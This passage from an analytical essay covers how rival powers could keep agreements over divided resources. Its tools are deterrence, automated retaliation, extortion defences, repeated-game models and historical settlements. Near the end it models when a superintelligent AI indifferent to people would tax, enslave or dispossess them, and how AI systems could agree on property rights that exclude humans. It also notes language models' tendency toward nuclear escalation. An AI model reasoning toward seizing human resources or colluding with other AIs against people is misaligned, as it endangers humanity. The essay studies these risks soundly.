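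This is closer to the hotline for written messages that Washington and Moscow set up after the Cuban missile crisis than to the ABM Treaty. An alert channel could stop one government from mistaking the other's accident for an attack, which would help under any form of deterrence. Bessent's listed aims did not include inspections, penalties or limits on what either country may build.

### Retaliation without a human decision

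A state could also try to make its threats more believable by taking the decision away from its leaders. Forethought suggests that each power could give authority to AI systems that would answer a breach even when doing so no longer benefited their owner. (A power could use similar systems to hold itself to the agreement.)

The Soviet Union built a partial version in the 1980s, called Perimeter and known in the West as the Dead Hand. Leaders could switch it on during a crisis. If it then detected nuclear explosions on Soviet soil and lost contact with the high command, it passed launch authority to a small crew in a bunker, who still had to start the launch. Some officers involved later said that Perimeter was meant to make a mistaken launch less likely, because leaders who knew that retaliation would follow their deaths could wait to check whether an alarm was real. However, Moscow kept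 the system secret, so it lost most of its value as a warning to others.

Automating retaliation mainly addresses doubts about whether the victim's leaders would order it. Suppose an attacker is 90% sure that the victim's forces would survive, but only 50% sure that its leaders would use them. The attacker then sees a 45% chance of retaliation. If a machine is certain to use any surviving forces, that chance doubles to 90%, and the victim can deter the same breach by threatening half as much harm. An AI system could also match its response to the breach, as Forethought observes, so its owner would not have to choose between ignoring a small theft and starting a war.

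But the rival has to believe that the system will do what its owner claims. The rival may suspect a hidden off-switch, or fear that the system will do much more than its owner admits. Full disclosure would settle both doubts, but it would also show the rival how to disable the system, or how large a breach it could commit without triggering a response. Forethought expects this kind of verification to be difficult.

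Accidents become more dangerous when nobody can call off the response. A system that correctly judges 99.9% of suspicious events will still make about one mistake a year if it examines a thousand events annually. Two such systems facing each other could each treat the other's mistaken response as a new breach. An outsider could also deceive one of them into attacking. *Against racing to AGI* cites 2024 research by Rivera and colleagues in which language models showed a worrying tendency towards nuclear escalation. Those models are now old, and better ones may have sounder judgment, but if a commitment cannot be reversed, nobody could correct the errors that remain.

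Presidents Biden and Xi agreed in November 2024 that people should keep control over any decision to use nuclear weapons, and Bessent's stated aim for the new dialogue is consistent with that. An automated system could impose non-nuclear penalties, such as suspending the offender's access to shared computing power or withholding a payment, and a human panel could reverse them if the alarm proved false. Such penalties would make accidents bearable, but they would not restrain a party close to a decisive advantage.

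### Extortion

The same machinery that makes a defensive threat believable can make a demand equally believable. A power could build a system that will devastate both sides unless its rival hands over part of its share. If the rival learns of the system in time, giving in may be its best response.

In Forethought's example, one power demands 3,000 of the other's 5,000 units and threatens to reduce it to a single unit if it refuses. A victim with linear utility should comply only if it thinks the threat is more than 60% likely to be real. One with logarithmic utility should comply at about 11%, because losing 3,000 units hurts it far less than ruin would. Caution therefore makes a party easier to extort as well as easier to deter.

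The obvious defence is to commit never to give in to threats, so that making them gains nothing. But if both sides can make binding commitments, each has a reason to commit first. One may build a system that always carries out its threats while the other builds one that never gives in, and both then suffer an outcome neither wanted.

Rival value systems are also vulnerable because each can often harm what the other cares about while giving up little that it values itself. Someone who wants to conquer a city, by contrast, has reason not to flatten it. In Tomasik's example, the deep ecologists could threaten to fill a new world with wild animals, which they would not mind but the animal welfarists would consider a catastrophe. The same differences in values that let each side compromise without giving up much also make such threats easy to carry out. Carrying them out can create outcomes that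 the victim thinks are worse than having nothing at all, so a calculation in which the worst result is one remaining unit understates the danger.

An agreement can at least help the parties tell extortion from deterrence. The RAND critics called MAIM's threats of sabotage "unilateral and coercive", while Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the bid for dominance is the real coercion. Without agreed terms, each side can describe its own threat as self-defence. Once the parties have written down who is entitled to what, they can more easily distinguish a threat to punish theft from a threat meant to accomplish it. They could also ban threats against each other's deepest values and treat building any system designed to carry out such threats as a breach.

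Tobias Baumann suggested another protection in *Using Surrogate Goals to Deflect Threats* (2018). An AI system acting for the animal welfarists could treat the destruction of some worthless object as though it were as bad as mass suffering. An extortionist could then threaten the object instead of animals and get the same concessions, and if the bargaining failed, no animal would suffer. For this to work, the extortionist must believe that the system cares about the object, and the system must not become more willing to give in to threats than before. Even if it works, the victim may still have to make concessions.

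## Agreements that each side keeps out of self-interest

Besides fearing retaliation, a party may keep a bargain because it expects to gain more from keeping it than from breaking it. Telser (1980), in *A Theory of Self-Enforcing Agreements*, analysed agreements that depend on this motive alone. Each party decides for itself whether to continue, and stops only if the immediate gain from stopping exceeds the expected present value of going on. No outsider looks for violations, assesses damages or imposes penalties. Telser explained in *A theory of self-enforcing agreements* (1987) that a party that discovers a breach can only end the agreement, and that nobody rules on whether the breach was deliberate.

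Rivals can use such an agreement without trusting each other or sharing any aims, provided that both want its benefits to continue.

### Patience and the value of future cooperation

Suppose two powers each receive 5 units in every period that they keep a deal. If one cheats, it gets 9 in that period. The other then ends the deal, and both get 1 in every later period. Cheating therefore gains 4 units at once and loses 4 in each later period.

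Whether this pays depends on the discount factor, δ, which is the value today of one unit that will arrive next period. Keeping the deal for ever is worth 5/(1 − δ), and cheating is worth 9 + δ/(1 − δ). The deal holds if δ is at least 0.5. In general, it holds if

δ ≥ (C − D) / (C − A)

where C is the payoff from cheating once, D is the payoff per period under the deal, and A is the payoff per period after it collapses.

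A period is the time the other side needs to notice a breach and respond. A power that values next year's units at 90% of this year's will keep the deal if its rival needs six years to do this, but not if its rival needs seven, because 0.9 to the seventh power is less than 0.5. Better inspection can therefore make up for impatience by shortening the period.

The same reasoning supports many different divisions. A split of 6 and 4 can also hold, as long as the power that gets 4 has a discount factor of at least 0.625. *Review of Economic Games and Strategic Behavior* (Rasmusen 1999) cites the "folk theorem" of game theory, according to which an endlessly repeated game of this kind has infinitely many equilibria, meaning outcomes that no party can improve for itself by changing only its own conduct. Permanent mutual cheating is one of them. The theorem shows that rivals could keep a fair division,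 but not that they will find one or agree on which to adopt. An arbitrary marker such as Westphalia's 1624 reference date can help them choose.

Ending cooperation for good is also a drastic response to what may have been a mistake. If inspectors wrongly report a breach in 5% of periods, a deal that ends at the first report has only a 36% chance of lasting 20 periods. The parties could instead suspend cooperation temporarily. With a discount factor of 0.9, a cheat would lose 6.84 units from a two-period suspension, more than the 4 it gained by cheating.

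### When one breach can win everything

These calculations assume that the victim can still respond. Suppose instead that a breach has a probability w of winning outright, and that the winner gets 10 units in every period for ever. If the bid fails, the cheat gets 9 once and 1 ever after, as before. Averaged over all periods, with later ones discounted, the deal holds only if

5 ≥ 10w + (1 − w)(9 − 8δ)

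| Discount factor | Highest chance of outright victory at which the deal still holds |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0% |
| 0.6 | 14% |
| 0.8 | 32% |
| 0.9 | 39% |
| 0.99 | 43.9% |
| Approaching 1 | 44.4% |

An infinitely patient party ignores the one-off payoff of 9 and compares a certain 5 for ever with a gamble that yields 10 for ever if it wins and 1 for ever if it loses. The gamble is better when w, the chance of winning, exceeds 4/9, or about 44%. More patience cannot raise this threshold, because the gains from winning last as long as the gains from cooperating. A durable agreement therefore needs some limit on decisive breaches, however much the parties care about the future.

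The 44% limit depends on the payoffs. It is lower than the 50% in Forethought's example because a party whose bid fails here keeps a tenth of the prize instead of almost nothing. If the units were resources and the parties valued them logarithmically, the limit would be about 70%.

Forgiveness also becomes dangerous when a single breach can bring outright victory. At a discount factor of 0.9, the threat to end the deal for good deters any bid for victory with less than a 39% chance of success. If a failed bid brings only a two-period suspension, a 6% chance is enough to make the attempt worthwhile. An agreement can punish small violations mildly, but it needs a much harsher penalty for an attempt to win outright.

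### Devices that make a deal easier to keep

Thomas Schelling observed in *The Strategy of Conflict* that people who do not trust each other can divide a large exchange into many small ones, so that no one ever has much to gain by cheating. If this reduces the payoff from cheating from 9 to 6, the deal in the example holds at a discount factor as low as 0.2. But each step must also have only a small effect on the balance of power, which is why step-by-step disarmament does not remove the danger in Walter's account of civil wars.

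Schelling also discussed hostages, which rulers used for centuries. In 1360 John II of France left dozens of them with the English, including two of his sons, as security for his ransom. One son escaped in 1363, when the ransom was far in arrears, and John went back to London as a prisoner. Something of value can also serve as a hostage. Suppose the two powers have a discount factor of 0.3 and so would normally cheat. If each has deposited something that it values at 2.3 units and would forfeit by cheating, both keep the deal.

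A party that holds a pledge may be tempted to invent a violation so that it can keep the pledge. Oliver Williamson, in *Credible Commitments* (1983), therefore recommended pledges that are precious to the giver but of little use to the holder. Rivals with different values have many such pledges to offer. In Tomasik's example, the deep ecologists could put a favourite wilderness under the control of the animal welfarists, who would not want to preserve it. However, the welfarists would lose little by destroying it, so the pledge would also help them extort concessions. A pledge also does little to deter a giver that expects to win outright, since the winner can take it back unless the loser destroys it first.

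Vetoes and shared offices help prevent breaches. If both communities must consent to any change in the rules, the larger one cannot vote away the smaller one's share, which is why Catholics and Protestants in the Holy Roman Empire voted separately on disputed matters after 1648. Shared offices also let each side see how the other uses the treasury and the police. These arrangements often cause deadlock, however, and a veto restrains only those who still respect the constitution.

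When the parties are large groups, some members will break the rules whatever their leaders want. James Fearon and David Laitin's *Explaining Interethnic Cooperation* (1996) compares two ways to deal with this. In a "spiral", one person's offence ends cooperation between the two groups, and fear of this deters offences. Under "in-group policing", the victim's group ignores the offence and relies on the offender's own group to punish him. This is often more accurate, because outsiders may know only which community the offender belongs to, while his neighbours know who he is. Both groups have a reason to police their own members properly, since the alternative is a feud that harms everyone.

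If 1,000 laboratories each had a 0.1% chance of violating a treaty in a given year, the chance of at least one violation would be 63%, so a treaty that ended with the first violation would probably not last a year. With in-group policing, the treaty could survive violations because each government would find and punish its own offenders and show its rival that it had done so. If an offender went unpunished, the rival would still have to judge whether the government had failed to catch the offender or had secretly approved the violation. Punishment would also be harder in a community defined by its values, because members may admire someone who broke the agreement for the sake of the community's deepest beliefs.

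### The Swiss cantons after 1531

The Swiss Confederation had no king or central government, and the Diet of its thirteen cantons could rarely compel any of them to do anything. In October 1531 the Catholic cantons of central Switzerland defeated Protestant Zürich at Kappel. The peace that followed let each canton keep its own faith. In the "common lordships", territories that several cantons ruled together, Protestant parishes could continue, but Catholics could restore their worship and Protestants could not gain new parishes.

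The cantons did not fight another religious war until 1656, partly because of the common lordships. Catholic and Protestant cantons took turns appointing the governors and shared the income, so both would have lost by breaking up the Confederation. Neither bloc could easily conquer the other, since Zürich and Bern were richer and more populous, while the Catholics had most of the votes in the Diet and good defensive terrain. France also had some influence. It paid cantons of both faiths for the right to recruit soldiers and did not want those soldiers to fight each other at home.

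The 1531 terms were weak because they reflected the result of one battle. Protestants resented their inferior position in the common lordships, and the Protestant cities of Zürich and Bern were strong enough to think they could change it. In 1655 Protestants from the village of Arth fled to Zürich to escape persecution by Catholic Schwyz. Zürich and Bern went to war over this the next January, but the Catholics won at Villmergen and the peace left the old terms largely in place. In 1712 Zürich and Bern fought again, this time over a revolt against the abbot of St Gall, and won. The new peace gave both faiths equal standing in the common lordships and took some of those lands away from the Catholic cantons.

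Each war lasted only months, and the winners did not try to abolish the losers' religion or annex their home cantons. In the example's terms, even a successful breach did not yield 10 for ever. The cantons could therefore fight, change the terms and go back to governing together. They had no common government until 1848, after the mostly Protestant and liberal majority had defeated a league of Catholic cantons in a war of less than a month.

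### The Huguenots' fortified towns

In France, the weaker side received the means to defend the rights it was promised. Henry IV, a Protestant leader who had converted to Catholicism, ended decades of religious war with the Edict of Nantes in 1598. It gave the Huguenots (French Protestants) the right to worship in specified places, access to public office and special courts with judges of both faiths. In separate documents, the king let them hold about 150 fortified places for eight years and agreed to pay many of the garrisons.

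The towns discouraged the crown from breaking its word. But Henry had granted them for a limited time, and although the crown extended the term several times, his successors disliked having armed subjects who held their own assemblies and negotiated with foreign states. In 1620 Louis XIII marched an army into Protestant Béarn to restore Catholic worship, and the Huguenots took up arms. They lost many of their towns in the war that followed. Some of their nobles rebelled again in 1625, which strengthened the argument at court that leaving any Huguenot fortress alone was dangerous.

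The French royal army besieged La Rochelle, the Huguenots' strongest port, from 1627 to 1628. English fleets failed to relieve the city, and hunger killed more than half of its people before it surrendered. The Peace of Alès in 1629 left the Huguenots their freedom of worship but took away their fortresses and political assemblies.

The remaining rights lasted another 56 years, so the towns had not been their only protection. The crown still valued Protestant taxpayers and Protestant allies abroad. But its reasons for tolerance weakened, and the Huguenots could no longer punish it for changing policy. Louis XIV revoked the edict in 1685, and some 200,000 Huguenots fled.

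The Catholic and Protestant Swiss cantons shared revenues that both sides wanted to keep, and neither side could disarm the other. The Huguenots were perhaps a twentieth of the French population, and the crown's army was growing. Their fortresses protected them as long as the king had more to lose than gain by attacking, but the fortresses also gave him a reason to attack.

### Slave and free states in the Senate

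In the United States, the slaveholding states relied on a veto in the Senate. The free states' population grew faster, and by the 1850s they held more than three-fifths of House seats. But every state had two senators, so the South could block antislavery laws as long as there were as many slave states as free ones. In 1820 Congress agreed to admit Maine as a free state and Missouri as a slave state, which left twelve of each. It kept the numbers roughly equal for the next thirty years, with fifteen of each in 1848.

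Barry Weingast argues in *Political Stability and Civil War* (1998) that the balance between free and slave states in the Senate gave each side a veto, which made the Union's promises to slaveholders believable. In 1846 and 1847 the House voted to ban slavery from land taken from Mexico, and the ban failed in the Senate. To keep the balance, both sides needed a steady supply of new states. California joined as a free state in 1850 with no slave state to match it, and little of the remaining territory suited plantation farming. In 1854 Congress repealed the line that had closed most of the northern plains to slavery. Settlers fought over Kansas, and opponents of the repeal founded the Republican Party. By 1860 there were eighteen free states and fifteen slave states. Abraham Lincoln won that year's presidential election without carrying any slave state, and seven slave states left the Union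 before he took office.

Some of the South's protection came from the Democratic Party, because northern Democrats needed southern votes and often supported slaveholders in return, so the Senate count explains less than Weingast's account might suggest. But migration was steadily undermining the balance that both protections depended on, and southern leaders could see this, which put them in the position of Fearon's declining state.

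The North and the South also accused each other of failing to control their own members. Several northern states obstructed the return of people who had escaped from slavery, and many northerners mourned John Brown as a martyr after Virginia hanged him for trying to start a slave revolt in 1859. Slaveholders saw this as a failure of in-group policing, while the northerners involved thought the rule itself was monstrous.

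They were right. While the two groups of states kept their bargain, the number of enslaved people grew from about 1.5 million in 1820 to nearly 4 million in 1860. The agreement had no terms to benefit enslaved people because they had no power to demand any.

### Evidence from cease-fires and power-sharing

Studies of many agreements can show which of these devices are associated with longer peace. Cease-fires between states are the closest match for agreements among rivals who each keep an army. In *Scraps of Paper?*, Fortna (2003) asked why one cease-fire in the Arab-Israeli war of 1948 failed within three months while the next lasted for years, and why peace has held better between the two Koreas than between India and Pakistan. She analysed 48 cease-fires in wars that ended between 1946 and 1997.

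The useful terms in those cease-fires met several requirements of the repeated game. *Peace Agreement Provisions and the Durability of Peace* (Kane, 2019) reports that some increased what an attacker stood to lose, some specified what counted as compliance and let the parties verify it, and others kept troops apart or gave the two sides a way to deal with accidents. The measures associated with longer peace included demilitarised zones and joint commissions for settling disputes, but also outside guarantees and peacekeepers, so the study does not show that the parties could have kept the peace entirely alone.

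Fortna found that stronger agreements lasted longer even when she controlled for conditions that make peace easier or harder, such as how decisive and destructive the last war was and how strong each side was. This makes it less likely that stronger agreements last longer only because rivals already inclined towards peace sign them, though no list of controls can fully capture how much two governments want peace.

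In *Institutionalizing Peace*, Hartzell and Hoddie (2003) studied 38 negotiated settlements of civil wars reached between 1945 and 1998. They distinguished four kinds of power-sharing: political, which divides government posts or gives groups a veto; territorial, which gives groups regional autonomy; military, which divides or merges the armed forces; and economic, which divides resources under state control. The more of these a settlement combined, the longer peace lasted. Kane reports that when Hartzell and Hoddie tested each kind separately in 2005, territorial and military power-sharing each had a significant effect, while political and economic power-sharing did not.

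These results come largely from the same settlements as the hazard ratio of 0.04 for territorial autonomy, so they don't independently confirm it, but later studies of other agreements have mostly found the same pattern. *From Words to Deeds* (Jarstad and Nilsson 2008) examined whether the parties to agreements signed between 1989 and 2004 had carried out their promises. Of the 83 agreements signed in that period, 70 provided for some form of power-sharing. Peace was more likely to last once the parties had fully carried out military or territorial terms, but carrying out political terms made no significant difference.

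The reported effects are too large to take literally. Jarstad and Nilsson give hazard ratios of about 3 in a billion billion for completed military terms and 6 in a billion billion for completed territorial ones. A number that small usually means no agreement in the group failed, as with Walter's guaranteed settlements. The groups were also small. Of the 46 agreements with only one kind of power-sharing, 20 had territorial terms and nine had military ones.

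It is also unclear what causes the pattern. Jarstad and Nilsson argue that giving up territory or military control is a sacrifice, so a party that does it shows that it intends to keep the peace. If so, the concession partly reveals an existing intention, and rivals could not get the same benefit by copying the clause. Other researchers think that governments find these concessions easier to make than sharing the cabinet, and keep them for that reason. Rivals would have reason to ask for painful terms if the first explanation is right, but to avoid them if the second is.

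A third possibility is that territory and soldiers affect the chance of a decisive breach. A president can dismiss a minister in an afternoon, but needs much longer to subdue a region with its own police. Robert Mugabe's preference for controlling the army rather than parliament fits this idea. If it is correct, political offices increase what each side gets from the deal, while territory and forces keep w below the level at which the deal fails. Vetoes would then need territory or forces to back them. Kane notes that Philip Martin's 2013 study found no link between minority vetoes and lasting peace, though legislative seats reserved for groups seemed to help in some of his models.

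Not everyone accepts that power-sharing helps. Pospieszna and Schneider (2013) found in *The Illusion of “Peace through Power-sharing”* that neither proportional representation nor greater autonomy prevented war from recurring. They also found that how a war ends influences whether a country adopts such rules. Some of the disagreement comes from differing definitions, since one strict count includes only nine cases of power-sharing after civil wars since 1945.

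The military results also have limited relevance to states that would stay separate. Jarstad and Nilsson's evidence is about former enemies who merge their armies. They did not count terms that let each side keep its own forces, because such terms do not share power. Walter's observation that outside guarantees can be weaker where power-sharing is stronger comes from similar wars. Fortna's cease-fires are better evidence for rivals who would keep their own forces.

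### Growing in agreed proportion

Forethought suggests that great powers could turn a division of future resources into a repeated game. Both would grow at agreed rates, so that neither's share changed much. Each would respond if the other grew too fast or tried to take more. For this to work, Forethought says, each power must be able to observe the other's resources and capabilities, no single breach may be decisive, and both must care enough about future cooperation. In the repeated game, observation shortens the period before a response, balanced growth keeps w low, and the discount factor measures how much each power cares about future cooperation.

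Rapid growth makes the last condition easier to meet. If every payoff in the example doubled each period, a power with a discount factor of 0.3 would act as though the factor were 0.6 and keep the deal. The 44% limit would not change, because growth also increases the value of victory.

Faster growth also leaves less time to catch a cheat. Suppose both powers have agreed to double in size every year, but one secretly grows by 110% instead of 100%. It gains 5% on its rival each year and would need about 14 years to become twice as strong as its rival. If these growth rates were monthly, it would need about 14 months, and inspectors would have to work twelve times as fast to catch it before it gained the same lead.

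The natural response to a small breach is to match it. If one power builds 2% more capacity than the agreement allows, the other does the same until the first removes the excess. The threat is believable because matching costs little, and it removes most of the first power's gain. But matching can also set off a race if each side suspects the other of building more than is needed to match the original breach.

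The parties would also have to decide which quantities to keep in proportion. The same amount of energy could run factories, weapons or simulated minds, and powers with different values would use it differently. One that spent most of its share on art or worship could be outgunned while still holding half the resources. The agreement might therefore have to set a separate limit on each capability that matters in war. Each limit would need its own inspections, and some of these capabilities may be hard to inspect because they consist mostly of software.

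### Agreements with a deadline

A power that does not know what it will want in 50 years may prefer a shorter commitment. Forethought considers an agreement that covers only the resources likely to be useful within, say, 20 years, with a promise to renegotiate near the end of that period. A shorter agreement also does less damage if the leaders who signed it did not understand the AI advice they were getting.

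A fixed end date weakens the incentive to cooperate. In the last period of the example, a power that cheats gets 9 instead of 5 and has no future cooperation to lose, so both cheat. Each can foresee this, so neither has anything to lose by cheating in the period before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier period. Real parties do not usually reason that far ahead, but Forethought expects them to race for a strong position as the deadline approaches, which could break the original deal. A power that is ahead by then will also demand terms that reflect its lead.

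An uncertain ending is much less harmful. If the deal has a 20% chance of ending in any period for reasons outside the parties' control, a discount factor of 0.9 effectively falls to 0.72, which is still well above 0.5. The parties could also renew the deal long before it expires. For example, if they extended a 20-year agreement by one year every year, they would always have 20 years of cooperation to lose.

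Forethought cites the Antarctic Treaty of 1959 as a precedent. The treaty provided for a review after 30 years, partly because the signatories did not know what the continent's resources would be worth. A review is safer than an expiry date because the old terms stay in force while the parties argue about new ones. When the Huguenots' eight-year right to their towns expired, by contrast, the crown needed only to refuse an extension, and the Huguenots had to ask the king for a favour or threaten him.

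### Restraint by a powerful AI

All these arrangements assume that the parties can hurt each other by withdrawing cooperation. In *Some economics of artificial super intelligence*, Thompson (2025) asks what would restrain a superintelligent AI that cared nothing for people and wanted only something they own, such as zinc. He assumes away humanity's advantages one at a time.

If governments can punish theft credibly, the AI buys the zinc. If they cannot, but people can move to the territory of a rival AI, it takes only some of the zinc so that they will stay. If there is nowhere to go, the AI still has an "encompassing interest" in human output, an idea that Thompson borrows from the economist Mancur Olson's work on autocrats. People who lose everything stop producing, so a patient AI taxes them instead. Let S be its gain from taking everything now, T its gain per period from taxing, and s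 what it could take per period after production had fallen. Taxing is better if

δ ≥ (S − T) / (S − s)

With values of 9, 5 and 1, the AI needs a discount factor of at least 0.5, as in the two-power example. Thompson expects the AI to be patient because a digital system has no natural lifespan.

In his bleakest case, the AI has only one chance to take anything. People can then produce just enough for themselves until the AI pays in advance for more, since it cannot steal goods that don't exist yet. Peter Leeson described producers in precolonial west central Africa who dealt with bandits this way. The AI pays if the discounted value of trade exceeds what it could gain elsewhere. If trade is worth 5 to it and ignoring people is worth 3, its discount factor must be at least 0.6.

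Thompson concludes that the worst outcome requires an AI that is short-sighted and that people can neither punish nor escape. This conclusion depends on the AI needing human labour, because only then does it get more from taxing people (T) than it could get after taking everything (s). If it could use the seized land and energy to produce 6 units per period with its own machines, s would exceed T, and taking everything would be better for it at any discount factor. Patience would even make the AI more likely to take everything, because a patient AI would be more willing to invest resources up front in replacing people.

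Thompson's answer is comparative advantage. Even an AI that is better at everything may prefer to leave simple work to people and concentrate on what only it can do. Some trade could therefore benefit both, but it might not earn people enough to pay for the food, land and energy they need to live. Horses could still do useful work after tractors arrived, yet the number of horses and mules in the United States fell from over 25 million around 1915 to about 3 million by 1960.

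The outcomes that Thompson counts as avoiding catastrophe can also be very bad. He accepts that enslavement fits his model, and expects a patient owner to provide food, education and health care when these increase output.

### Whether the strong would protect the weak

Another hope is that several powerful AI systems would need property rights to deal with one another, and that the same rules would protect people. *Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, part of the online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), argues that two AI systems can agree to respect each other's property without agreeing that most of the Earth belongs to people who could not defend it. It adds that an AI that robbed people would not need to worry about its reputation with other AIs, just as a farmer who takes eggs from a hen is not suspected of stealing from his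 neighbours.

The essay adds that AI systems may be able to inspect each other's minds, or jointly design a successor they all trust, while people could not tell an honest design from a fraudulent one. It compares laws that leave humanity in charge to a city whose human residents must obey its mice, an arrangement that will predictably end, though no one can predict when. If Anyone Builds It also calls it doubtful that there will be several comparable AI systems, since one might dominate or they might merge.

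History gives this objection a good deal of support. The American states kept a bargain for decades at the expense of millions of enslaved people. In *Partial Peace*, a study of civil wars, Nilsson found that leaving some rebel groups out of a settlement did not make the signatories less likely to keep peace with one another, even when the excluded groups kept fighting. According to *Peace for our time*, an article on power-sharing and rebellion, the reduction in violence does not extend beyond the groups that signed. So the strong can have a stable peace among themselves while outsiders get nothing from it.

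One reply is that the strong may be unsure of staying strong. An AI system that expects more capable successors might want a general rule against robbing the weak, because it could one day be weak itself. This would protect people only if AI systems could not agree on a narrower rule that left people out. American slaveholders easily drew such a line by race, and a line between AI systems and people would be easier to draw.

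People could also try to secure their position while the strong still need them. The Huguenots kept their freedom of worship for half a century after losing their fortresses, so rights can survive for some time after the power that won them is gone. But the Huguenots kept that freedom only as long as the king allowed it, and if a superintelligent AI revoked people's rights, they might have nowhere to flee.

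A weak party is better protected when a strong one cares about it. The Calvinists of Heidelberg recovered their church in 1720 because Protestant princes elsewhere closed Catholic churches on their behalf. If even one powerful party to an agreement valued human welfare, it could demand protection for people as part of its share, and the others would have the same reasons to respect that term as any other. People would then depend on that party staying strong and continuing to care about them.

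## Arbiters who judge but cannot punish

Rivals who keep a bargain out of fear or self-interest can still disagree about whether one of them has broken it. They can take the question to an arbiter, a person, court or AI system that rules on disputes but cannot enforce its rulings itself. The loser can ignore the ruling, yet states and communities have often asked for rulings and sometimes obeyed them even when complying meant a large loss.

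### How a ruling changes behaviour

Suppose two powers claim the same asteroid, which is worth 10 to either. If both press the claim, they fight and each ends up with −5. If only one presses it, that power gets 10 and the other gets 0. Each would press if it expected the other to hold back, and hold back otherwise. A ruling leads both to expect that the winner will press and the loser will hold back. The loser prefers 0 to −5, so it gives way even if it thinks the judge was wrong. Tom Ginsburg and Richard McAdams, in *Adjudicating in Anarchy* (2004), explain much of the influence of international courts this way.

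The arbiter can choose only among outcomes that both parties prefer to fighting. In Fearon's quarrel over $100, war is worth $30 to each side. A judge can expect the loser to accept $35, but a loser awarded $20 will fight. If power later shifts, one side may come to prefer fighting to a ruling it once accepted.

An arbiter can also establish who broke the agreement. If it reviewed the inspectors' reports in the earlier example and rejected nine in ten of the false ones, the deal's chance of lasting 20 periods would rise from 36% to 90%. Each party's own agents will interpret the treaty too, but the other side has little reason to believe them.

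Outsiders can use a ruling to decide whom to blame. Lenders, trading partners and neutral states may avoid a party that defies a judge it accepted beforehand. A ruling can also protect leaders at home, because they can blame the judges for unpopular concessions. Todd Allee and Paul Huth, in *Legitimizing Dispute Settlement* (2006), studied nearly 1,500 observations of territorial disputes and found that governments were more likely to seek a legal ruling when they expected concessions to be unpopular.

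### A judge for travelling merchants

Milgrom, North and Weingast (1990) worked out when reputation alone can make people obey a judge in *The Role of Institutions in the Revival of Trade*. They drew on the Champagne fairs, where merchants from across Europe met in the twelfth and thirteenth centuries. A merchant who sold bad cloth there could be far away before the buyer noticed.

In each period of the model, every trader meets a partner they have never met before. If both are honest, each earns 1. A trader who cheats an honest partner gets α, which is more than 1, and the partner makes a loss. Since no future partner will hear about the cheating, everyone cheats.

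A judge who keeps records can change this. Before a trade, each partner pays a fee Q to ask whether the other has an unpaid judgment against him. After the trade, a victim can complain at a cost C, but only if he paid for the check beforehand. The judge finds out the truth and awards damages J. Nobody can make the cheat pay, but the judge records an unpaid award, and later partners refuse to deal honestly with him. Paying costs the cheat f(J), which may exceed J because some value can be lost in the transfer. With δ as the discount factor, honesty pays if

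(1 − Q)δ / (1 − δ) ≥ f(J) ≥ max[α − 1, f(C)]

The left side is the value of all future honest trade after fees. The cheat will pay damages only if they cost him no more than this, so an award that is too large will fail. The damages must also cost him at least α − 1, his extra profit from cheating, and give the victim enough to make a complaint worthwhile.

The judge can sustain honesty even when cheating yields 7, checking a partner's record costs a third of a unit, a complaint costs 3, and half of any payment is lost before it reaches the victim. The cheat must pay 6 for the victim to receive 3, which covers the complaint. At a discount factor of 0.9, the cheat's future trade is worth exactly 6, so he pays. Traders also have a selfish reason to check each other's records, because a trader who skips the check cannot complain, so his partner will cheat him.

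The judge may be dishonest too. He could threaten to report a false unpaid judgment unless an honest trader bribes him. Milgrom and colleagues describe an equilibrium in which traders expect anyone who pays once to face the same demand for ever. A trader therefore refuses and sits out one period, and the judge loses his fee. Refusing is the better choice if

α ≤ 1 + (1 − Q)(2δ − 1) / (1 − δ)

In the example above, the right side is about 6.3 and α is 7, so the condition fails. The threatened trader would do better to pay a small bribe, cheat his partner and leave the trade. Preventing this would require a discount factor of about 0.91 rather than 0.9, so keeping the judge honest takes slightly more patience than keeping the traders honest.

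The model does not solve the problem of a cheat who bribes the judge to hide a judgment against him. The cheat could then swindle another partner and share the profit with the judge. Milgrom and colleagues consider this the hardest kind of bribery to deter.

Historians have challenged the example. Edwards and Ogilvie (2012) conclude in *What Lessons for Economic Development Can We Draw from the Champagne Fairs?* that public institutions, rather than private judges, enforced contracts at the fairs. Even in the account by Milgrom and colleagues, the fairs' authorities controlled entry and jailed merchants they caught cheating. The mathematics does not depend on the history, but the fairs are poor evidence that a judge without force can enforce agreements alone.

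The model also needs many traders. A cheat loses access to all of them, while each honest merchant who turns him away can trade with someone else. If two great powers dominated the world, few outsiders could hurt them with a boycott, and a power with a decisive advantage would need no partners.

### Iceland's law without an executive

Around the year 1000, Iceland had a common law and a yearly assembly, the Althing, but no king. The main source for its conversion to Christianity is Ari Þorgilsson's *The Book of Icelanders*, written between about 1122 and 1133. Grønlie writes in *The Sagas and Conversion History* that most historians trust it more than the later sagas. A minority doubt it, partly because Ari was close to the descendants of a leading Christian.

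In his account, armed pagans and Christians came to the Althing and nearly fought, and each side renounced the other's laws. The Christians asked one of their own, Hall of Síða, to proclaim a separate law for them. Hall instead turned to the lawspeaker Thorgeir, who was still a pagan. In the translation in *Síðu-Halls saga ok sona hans* (2010), Hall paid Thorgeir to proclaim the law.

Thorgeir lay under his cloak for a day and a night. He then argued that dividing the law would destroy the peace, and both sides agreed to live under one law before he told them what it was. The law required everyone to accept baptism, but pagans could still leave unwanted infants to die, eat horse meat and sacrifice in secret. If witnesses caught them sacrificing, the penalty was three years' outlawry, according to Christianity Today's *Iceland Althings Work to Good*.

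Þorgilsson says these concessions ended a few winters later. Hurstwic's *Conversion in Iceland* credits Olaf Haraldsson, who became king of Norway in 1015, with persuading the Icelanders to give up their remaining pagan practices, which would mean some survived for at least fifteen years. In either case, the pagans had accepted baptism in return for terms that nobody was obliged to defend.

Thorgeir's method helped him because the parties had committed themselves before they knew who would lose, and because a pagan who ruled for the Christians was hard to accuse of favouring his own side. But the Christians also had a king's support. Antonsson, in *Iceland from the Settlement to 1400 CE*, recounts that Olaf Tryggvason of Norway had arrested prominent Icelanders after an earlier mission failed, and regards pressure from above as decisive throughout Scandinavia. Thorgeir may have given the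 pagans an orderly way to accept a conversion they could not have resisted for long.

The courts had the same weakness in ordinary disputes. Gogłoza (2020), in *Adjudication of Disputes in the Icelandic Commonwealth*, describes a society with developed lawmaking and courts but no organised executive. The winner of a case had to enforce the verdict himself, usually with a chieftain's help. *Viking Age Iceland Privatization of Power in the Tenth Century* (2022) calls this largely a pay-as-you-go system that reduced the cost of government to almost nothing.

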